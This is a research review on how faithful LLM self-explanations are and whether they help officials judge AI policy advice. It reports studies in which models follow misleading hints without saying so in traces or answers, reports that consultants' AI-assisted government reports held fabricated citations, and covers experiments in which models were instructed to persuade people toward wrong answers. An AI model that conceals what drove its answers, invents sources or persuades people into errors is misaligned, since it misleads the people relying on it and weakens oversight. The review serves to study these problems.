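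People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about its reasons than people who can also read its reasoning trace. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that the models had to select one option and their final answers left out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone reading only the answer doesn't learn about the hint. Even the trace sometimes omits it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it.

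Models may acknowledge helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If an official mentions the forecast she expects, and the model returns it with reasoning that doesn't mention her expectation, she may take it as independent confirmation.

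How much a trace reveals changes from one generation of models to the next, so these rates hold only for the models tested.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Hint tests work only if the hints change models' answers, and they change better models' answers less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask the more useful question of whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will say next.

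In their test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the model's answer turns on the patient's age, a faithful explanation should mention age, and the observer should do better when the second patient is older. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

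gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five other language models as observers. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gave gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. Qwen3-32B's gain was 35.6%, nearly half of its maximum possible gain of 77.8%.

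*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers more accurately and confidently, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

These results show that explanations are informative, but not that they come from self-knowledge, because any sensible account of why someone would give that answer might help an observer just as much. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping each explanation for one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). So models seem to have some knowledge of their own reasons that outsiders lack, but explanations from other models that gave the same answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

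That is fine as long as the model recommends the charge for ordinary reasons, such as traffic and air quality. An explanation that cites those reasons will then predict its answers for the next city. The same explanation will mislead if the model recommends the charge because it was listed first.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve.

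Moral dilemmas were the weakest area, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Judging whether a congestion charge is fair is more like the dilemmas. If a model's stated reason for advising against the charge is that people can't avoid it, an official may expect it to advise against parking fees near the hospital too, but she could easily be wrong. The tests also used only two-way choices based on short descriptions. Most policy advice is free text, and Mayne and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved how to extend the measure to it.

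### Training models to report on themselves

If models don't explain themselves reliably, developers could train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say whether and how its answer would change if the hint were removed. It was exactly right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. A different model trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour reached only 58.1%, so Qwen's access to its own workings seems to have helped considerably.

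Training also changes how the model behaves, so it might learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained a model on explanations of its old behaviour while penalising it for drifting too far from that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour still differed, its explanations matched the new one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for whether it judged people more kindly when they told their own story, and 63% for whether a user's stated role made it refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A contractor who adapts a model for a council shouldn't assume that its explanations match its new behaviour.

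*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to policy advice, because it concerns how a model weighs several criteria. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 characters with random preferences. One character, for example, was choosing a flat and cared to different degrees about ceiling height, natural light and other features. The training data never stated how much weight each feature had. When asked for these weights, the model gave figures that correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Training the model on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices in which the researchers had not instilled any weights.

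A council would like a model to report how much weight it gave to air quality and how much to the cost to drivers. But a correlation of 0.74 means the reported weights account for only about 55% of the variation in the real ones.

*Position* (2026) treats statements of confidence as part of the same problem, since a model that says "I am 70% sure" is also describing itself. Damani and colleagues' training method, which rewards the model for giving an honest probability, fits this view.

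Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that any of this work yet shows models monitoring their own internal states. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their activations and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well or better. In another test, models that could apparently detect tampering with their activations often also reported tampering when the researchers had only used an unusual prompt.

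If a model infers its reasons from the question instead of introspecting, its report will be wrong when the real cause is not the obvious one. This matters even to an official who only cares whether the report is accurate, because those are the cases where she most needs to know the cause. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such reports against more rigorous tests.

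### Sources that a reader can check

A reader can check a citation by looking up the source and seeing whether it exists and supports the claim. This doesn't require access to the model or running it a thousand times. Several governments have recently published reports whose citations nobody seems to have checked this way.

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the country's employment department a review, costing about A$440,000, of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited nonexistent works. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

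Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. If that is true, the findings and recommendations can't have come from the references. Rudge noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source.

A month later, *The Independent*, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province for nearly C$1.6 million. The firm said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations. If so, people wrote the claims first and a model then supplied evidence for them, so those citations were also after-the-fact explanations. That September, the broadcaster CBC reported that the province's education plan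 had at least 15 references to sources that did not exist. In the United States, the news site NOTUS found at least seven such references in the Trump administration's May 2025 report on children's health. The White House blamed formatting, though some of the links contained text that OpenAI's tools leave behind.

Fabricated references are the easiest kind of bad explanation to catch. It takes longer to catch a real study that doesn't support the claim, because someone has to read it. Readers can't tell when a cited study is real and supports the claim but had no influence on the model's answer. Letting a model search for sources should make fabricated references rarer but do little about the other two problems.

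When the answer is a calculation, there can be a better guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. If such a program produces the council's traffic forecast, it is a faithful explanation of how the number was calculated. An official can read the program, change the assumption about buses and run it again. The program won't show why the model used that formula, and nobody can write a program that determines whether the charge is fair.

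### Officials rationalise too

Defenders of AI advice can reply that human advisers are no better. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. A model does much the same thing when it favours the first option on a list and then gives air quality as its reason.

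People also report their reasons imperfectly. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation observed between the weights people say they give to different factors and the weights they actually use is about 0.80, not far above GPT-4o's 0.74 after training. Unfaithful explanations alone are therefore a poor reason to prefer an official's advice to a model's.

Another difference is scale. An official with a hidden bias affects only her own council, and her counterpart in the next town probably has different biases. If fifty councils give the same model their options in the same order, that order could tilt all fifty recommendations the same way. Each council would get a sensible explanation about its own roads and buses, and none would have reason to suspect a common cause.

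Models are easier than officials to test for hidden influences, because anyone with access can ask a model the same question 1,250 times with one detail changed. An official would remember the first time, so the same test would not work on her. A government that ran such tests could know more about the hidden influences on its model than about those on its own staff, though it would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

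Nobody can be questioned about a model's explanation and held responsible for it. If councillors suspect that an official backed the charge to please the mayor, they can question her, compare her account with her emails and ask her colleagues. She may still be rationalising, but she has to stand by what she says, and she can lose her job for lying. A model that gets the same question in a new conversation usually has no record of the first one and faces no penalty for a false answer, and it will write another after-the-fact explanation.

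So someone has to adopt the reasons as her own, which is also roughly what the law expects of a public body. An official can do this honestly for much of the advice. If she checks the model's arguments about buses and air quality and finds that they justify the charge, they become her reasons, whatever led the model to its recommendation. She can't do the same with the 70% figure, because she can't work it out herself, so she has to rely on how often the model's forecasts have come true.

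## Whether explanations help readers catch wrong advice

If a council official checks a model's arguments for a congestion charge and finds them sound, she can honestly adopt them as her own. But her check protects the council only if she would have noticed flaws in bad arguments. An explanation gives her something to check, which may help her find a mistake, but it may also make the mistake more convincing.

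### Persuasion and discrimination

Researchers test whether explanations help readers catch wrong advice by comparing how often readers accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice, called the false acceptance rate. The gap between the two rates measures discrimination, the readers' ability to tell right advice from wrong. If an explanation raises both rates by ten percentage points, readers agree with the model more often but their discrimination hasn't improved.

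Explanations can improve readers' decisions without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an official accepts 70% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, she accepts 56 of the 80 right ones and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 68 good decisions. If adding explanations raises both acceptance rates by ten points, she accepts 64 right recommendations and rejects 10 wrong ones, which makes 74 good decisions. But the gap between the rates is still 30 points, and she now accepts ten wrong recommendations instead of eight.

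More generally, if a share r of the advice is right and an explanation raises both rates by d, then:

change in accuracy = r × d − (1 − r) × d = (2r − 1) × d

Agreeing with an AI more often improves people's decisions whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An experiment with a mostly accurate AI can therefore find that explanations improve decisions when all they did was make people agree more often. Telling people that the system is usually right might have worked as well.

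Explanations that only persuade can still be useful. The official accepted eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, which is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It probably doesn't for the wording of a leaflet, but it might for a congestion charge, because a council may spend years undoing a bad one.

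### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of the AI's answers wrong, so participants could not improve their scores by agreeing more often. Each participant was a high school graduate who saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Participants knew enough mathematics and science to follow an argument, but few could have solved the problems themselves. Similarly, an official can often follow the reasoning behind a model's traffic forecast but could not have made the forecast.

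The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, a case for the answer, the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, and arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
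| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is harsher than their figures justify. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8, so if anything it helped people tell them apart. Three formats made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones: the two-sided explanation, the summary and, by a margin of 0.2 points, the trace. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation did so.

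The groups are too small to settle much. The answer-only and two-sided groups each gave 96 verdicts on wrong answers, accepting the answer in 52 and 45 cases respectively. That difference is about one standard error. Even if every verdict were independent, it would take about 94 people per group for the same percentage difference to reach two standard errors. The clearest effects are on right answers, where the trace and the one-sided explanation each raised acceptance by about two standard errors.

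The trace and the two-sided format tied for the best accuracy, at 60.4%. People who saw the trace accepted about seven percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who saw the two-sided format, but they were no better or worse at telling the two apart. The choice between these formats therefore depends on how harmful it would be to accept a wrong answer.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that were accepted, and the two can move in opposite directions. False trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. People accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation, but they also accepted many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

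Participants' sense of what helped them was a poor guide to what helped them judge answers correctly. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the AI had answered. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. A department that asked its staff which explanations they found most helpful might well choose the one-sided kind.

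### More agreement, no better decisions

Much government work, unlike an exam problem, has no single right answer. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task closer to a grant decision. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals in a real competition for health projects. The evaluators worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

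Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators screened better with either kind of AI help than with no AI. The written reasons made them follow the AI more often than the bare recommendations did, but their decisions were no better. There were also signs that the reasons led evaluators to reject unconventional proposals with high potential more often.

Evaluators agreed with the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent from one criterion to the next. But consistency is a weaker sign that advice is right when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a human expert who has studied the proposal, because a model can write a consistent case for failing almost any proposal if asked.

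*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues on the experiment, compared objective criteria (measurable facts) with subjective ones (matters of personal judgement). Written reasons made no significant difference on the objective criteria, but on the subjective ones evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons.

This may be because an attentive reader can look up a statement of fact but has little to check in a judgement that a project "lacks originality". In the mouse-tracking data, when the AI advised failing a proposal on an objective criterion, evaluators who clicked more on that advice were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with reasons. If the same holds for the council, a model's reasons will influence councillors more on whether the charge is fair than on how many cars enter the centre,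 even though the model has least claim to know better about fairness.

"Quality" is a less precise measure here than on an exam. As the working paper notes, it can be hard to tell how good a creative idea was even after someone has carried it out. So the written reasons may have helped in ways the researchers could not measure.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants did tasks with known answers, predicting whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw the facts of the case and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Most also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

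The explanations raised reliance, but only the neutral ones did so by a statistically significant amount. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggeration. Accuracy was about the same in every group, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate.

In an analysis that was not planned in advance, explanations increased people's reliance on the model's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. This may explain why higher reliance didn't improve accuracy. Even an equal increase would have been hard to see in the scores. With a model that is right 70% of the time, if people accepted both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only two points.

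The finding also fits older research on simpler AI systems, whose explanations often list the features behind a prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that such explanations often help people no more than the prediction alone. They also mention an exception, in which explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival.

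### Giving readers something to check

Sources seem to affect readers' reliance on answers differently from explanations. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested both in a 2025 experiment, summarised by Palod and colleagues, that used general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers.

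Sources plausibly help readers catch wrong advice, because a reader can test a claim against something the model didn't write. A reader who notices an inconsistency in an explanation can also conclude that at least one statement is wrong, even if she knows nothing about the subject. A developer who trains a model to write smoother explanations may remove some of these useful warnings without improving the answers.

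A citation can also mislead people who don't open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which citations increased trust even when they gave the claim little support. The paper's own study uses public and volunteered conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to examine how often people question AI answers in everyday use. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it.

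Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected appeals to authority made many errors, but even allowing for them, there were about 16 such appeals for every web address. The records may also be missing some links that users could see.

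The 28.7% figure excludes people who checked an answer elsewhere and then continued the conversation. It also includes every "Are you sure?", which asks the model to check its own answer. Because the researchers did not mark the answers as right or wrong, the figure measures how often people question a model but not how well they choose which answers to question.

Biswas and Lin identified the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned answers the most. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. Someone debugging a program soon finds out if the answer is wrong, but an official who asks for a draft briefing may never find out. Drafting is one of the main things officials use models for.

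### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best result for explanations comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description of the patient. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

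Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to accept wrong diagnoses. Those who saw it followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a few accompanying words did so between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, depending on whether those words were correct. The reasoning did make radiologists somewhat more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

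Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own score from 15 cases out of 20 to 16, so some of the radiologists' improvement may have come from the model's better diagnoses. In cases where the model was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured the step-by-step format. The study is good evidence for asking a model to reason before it answers, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps people catch mistakes.

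Radiologists did badly with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they still gave it as their own between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The model also made mistakes on different cases in different formats, so the errors in the list may have been more convincing. Still, when an official asks for five policy options, the good one may not be among them.

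### Lay people and family doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier's predictions were right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, or one of two visual explanations.

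| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation strengthened the effect of the AI's advice in both directions. It had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong, so it improves average accuracy only if:

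4.8 × r > 6.5 × (1 − r)

By this calculation, written explanations help on balance only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. An AI that was right half the time would have done more harm with them than without them. The overall differences between the formats were not statistically significant, but the larger loss from wrong advice was.

The explanations had a built-in weakness because GPT-4V wrote them to support a diagnosis the classifier had already made. The researchers also acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, the explanation matched the mole's features to textbook signs of melanoma, such as one half having a different shape from the other. The mole partly had these features, so a lay person could look at the photograph and think it confirmed the wrong diagnosis.

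In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases, typing their answers instead of choosing between two options. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that this was because the physicians relied on their own expertise.

But this task was very hard. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A physician who copied the AI's mistake but would have been wrong anyway would have looked as resilient as one who ignored the advice. On average, AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, which shows that they often followed it. Their accuracy improved less with the written explanation than with the prediction alone (17.7 points against 25.8), though that difference may be due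 to chance.

### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues have better evidence for an effect of expertise from a third group. They gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, which held the difficulty constant. The students depended on the AI more than the physicians did, but the difference was fairly small.

Experienced people can still be misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

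| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, all three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. These suggestions came without explanations. *From model failure to system harm* cites another experiment, with 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations based on the images did not significantly reduce this loss.

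Lane and colleagues found no benefit from expertise in their competition, as written reasons swayed the 72 experts about as much as the 156 community screeners. However, the researchers counted people as experts if they had worked for, sponsored or reviewed for the organisation that ran the competition. These people might have known the grant programme well but might not have known whether a particular water filter works.

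Whether the reader can check a particular answer seems to matter more than seniority. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern. Before seeing each answer, their participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation. Those who thought they could solve it with more time judged 47.4% correctly without an explanation and 64.0% with arguments for and against.

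People who already knew the answer scored lower with the two-sided format, at 61.5%. Some of these groups were tiny (61.5% would match eight correct verdicts out of thirteen), so the difference may be due to chance. A real effect would be plausible, though, because a reader who can solve the problem doesn't need to hear that the answer might be wrong, and an invented objection could lead her to abandon a correct judgement.

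A transport planner is thus an expert when the model cites traffic counts from her own city, but closer to a lay person when the same briefing covers how the charge will affect household budgets. If the model writes both parts equally confidently, her trust in the part she can check may carry over to the part she can't.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is that people should form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the order. Half the participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. The rest saw the suggestion from the start, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it after the researchers hid the suggestion.

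Final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI first or second, for both lay people and physicians. According to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. That claim rests largely on the share of people the researchers called deferential, meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. When people saw the AI first, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and 19.0 points higher among physicians who saw written explanations.

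That measure is rough because each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5% of the time, would miss all of those cases about three times in four, and the researchers would then have classed him as deferential. The larger share classed as deferential among physicians who saw the AI first may still reflect its influence, but the data are weak evidence about any individual.

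Deciding first also has a drawback, because someone who has committed to an answer may keep it even when the AI's suggestion is better. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved physicians' accuracy, but suggestions given after the physicians had formed a hypothesis made little difference. If the AI is usually right, a procedure that makes people harder to influence will lead them to reject more good advice than bad.

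Officials have a stronger reason to decide before reading the model's advice when their department wants to know what its own staff think. If an official writes down her forecast for the congestion charge before reading the model's, anyone can see whether the model changed her mind, which even she may not know if she reads the model's forecast first. The department can also measure how she relies on the model in real work by comparing her forecasts before and after the advice with what happened.

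Writing down a first answer takes effort, however, and officials with many briefings to write may put down a token one. Biswas and Lin cite similar measures, which force people to think before they accept an AI's advice, as reducing overreliance but requiring more effort. It would be sensible to keep such measures for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### How far this applies to officials

The participants in these experiments were school leavers, online volunteers, doctors and competition screeners. The screeners' work was the most like an official's, because they applied a set of criteria to written proposals, as a civil servant does when awarding grants, and had no answer key. The finding that reasons raised agreement without improving decisions probably applies to that sort of work.

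The exam and medical results are harder to apply to a forecast. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment learned after every case whether they had been right, and they still did no better with explanations. A council official has to wait a year to learn whether a traffic forecast was right, and she may have changed jobs by then. She therefore has far less chance to learn which of the model's explanations to trust.

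However, an official can do things that the experiments did not allow or encourage, such as spending a week on the question, ringing the bus operator or asking a colleague who disagrees with her. If she uses that time to check the model's claims, she should catch more mistakes than someone judging eight exam problems in about 20 minutes. *From model failure to system harm* cites work on oversight which argues that the person overseeing a model needs the knowledge to judge its advice, room to think, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to intervene. An official who has an hour to turn a model's draft into a briefing may have the authority but lack the other three.

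A long run of good answers could make this worse. Dratsch and colleagues established their system's credibility with only ten correct suggestions. An official may have used her chatbot for a year without noticing an error, though some of its answers were perhaps wrong.

Advice on whether the charge is fair has no false acceptance rate. Researchers can still measure whether a model's reasons changed a councillor's mind and whether she understood the facts better afterwards.

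Most of the models in these experiments are also old. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations for the same cases, compared the texts, and do not expect the newer explanations to change the pattern. The models' accuracy has changed more. If a model is right 95% of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by ten percentage points leads readers to accept 9.5 more right recommendations in every hundred, and only 0.5 more wrong ones. For most decisions, an explanation that only persuades would then still be useful. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same explanation leads readers to accept six more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. To know which case applies, a department needs the model's error rate on the department's own questions, and for most policy advice nobody has measured it.

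## Persuasion and two-sided argument on policy questions

An official can learn how often a model is wrong by using it if someone eventually reveals the right answers, as happens with exam questions and skin disease diagnoses. On many policy questions, she can't look the answer up and may never learn it. She then has to judge the advice by its arguments, and a bad adviser can keep her trust for years.

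### Trust without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and stating their confidence. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. A "helpful" version argued for the right answer on the first four questions discussed, and an "unhelpful" version argued for the wrong one. The fifth question measured how far participants would follow the adviser.

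In the third experiment, the researchers told half the participants, chosen at random, the right answer after each question. The fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and confidently (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model persuaded participants.

| | Helpful so far | Unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|
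| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The safe conclusion is that people without feedback trusted a model that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, which used questions people were unsure about and gave no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

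The 67% is also worrying, because the model was wrong on that question. Two thirds of the people who had learned that it was reliable gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback on the model's past performance didn't help them recognise a bad argument. A council whose model has an excellent record would run the same risk the first time the model made a serious mistake.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in models and lose it rather than gain it. Their third experiment only partly fits this, because feedback raised reliance on the helpful model (from 38% to 67%) about as much as it lowered reliance on the unhelpful one.

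People without feedback did notice some of the model's errors. When they disagreed with it during the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting a wrong answer didn't make them warier of the model on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An official does something similar if she deletes a doubtful claim from a model's draft and then trusts the next paragraph as much as before.

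Feedback doesn't always help enough. In the first experiment, where people were unsure of their answers, 61% followed a model they had just seen get four questions wrong.

Policy advice mostly resembles the condition without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback can arrive late, reflect several causes at once, or never arrive, as on political questions that nobody settles. Feedback on a congestion charge has all of these problems.

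The experiments needed questions with known answers so that a model could be made reliably wrong. The participants in the first three were students at one American university, and they earned nothing for correct answers. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether the results extend to politics and ethics, where people's views are often part of their identity. A councillor who has campaigned against road charges for a decade will probably defend that position harder than a student defends an answer about a balloon.

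### How far a conversation moves political opinions

Researchers can measure persuasion without knowing the right answer by asking people how much they agree with a policy before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to persuade the person of a set position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They measured the effect as the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between these people and a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

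The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Some changes to the models or their instructions increased the effect much more than others.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
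| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The second method made Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a lobby group wouldn't need a large budget to build a persuasive model. The small effect of personalization in the last row is more reassuring, because many people fear that AI will persuade them by exploiting what it knows about them. Psychological techniques did little better. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use a canvassing method built on personal experience, were less persuasive than models told to be as persuasive as they could.

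In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and with 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, got paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

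The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters' persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The advantage also appeared in a separate experiment where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

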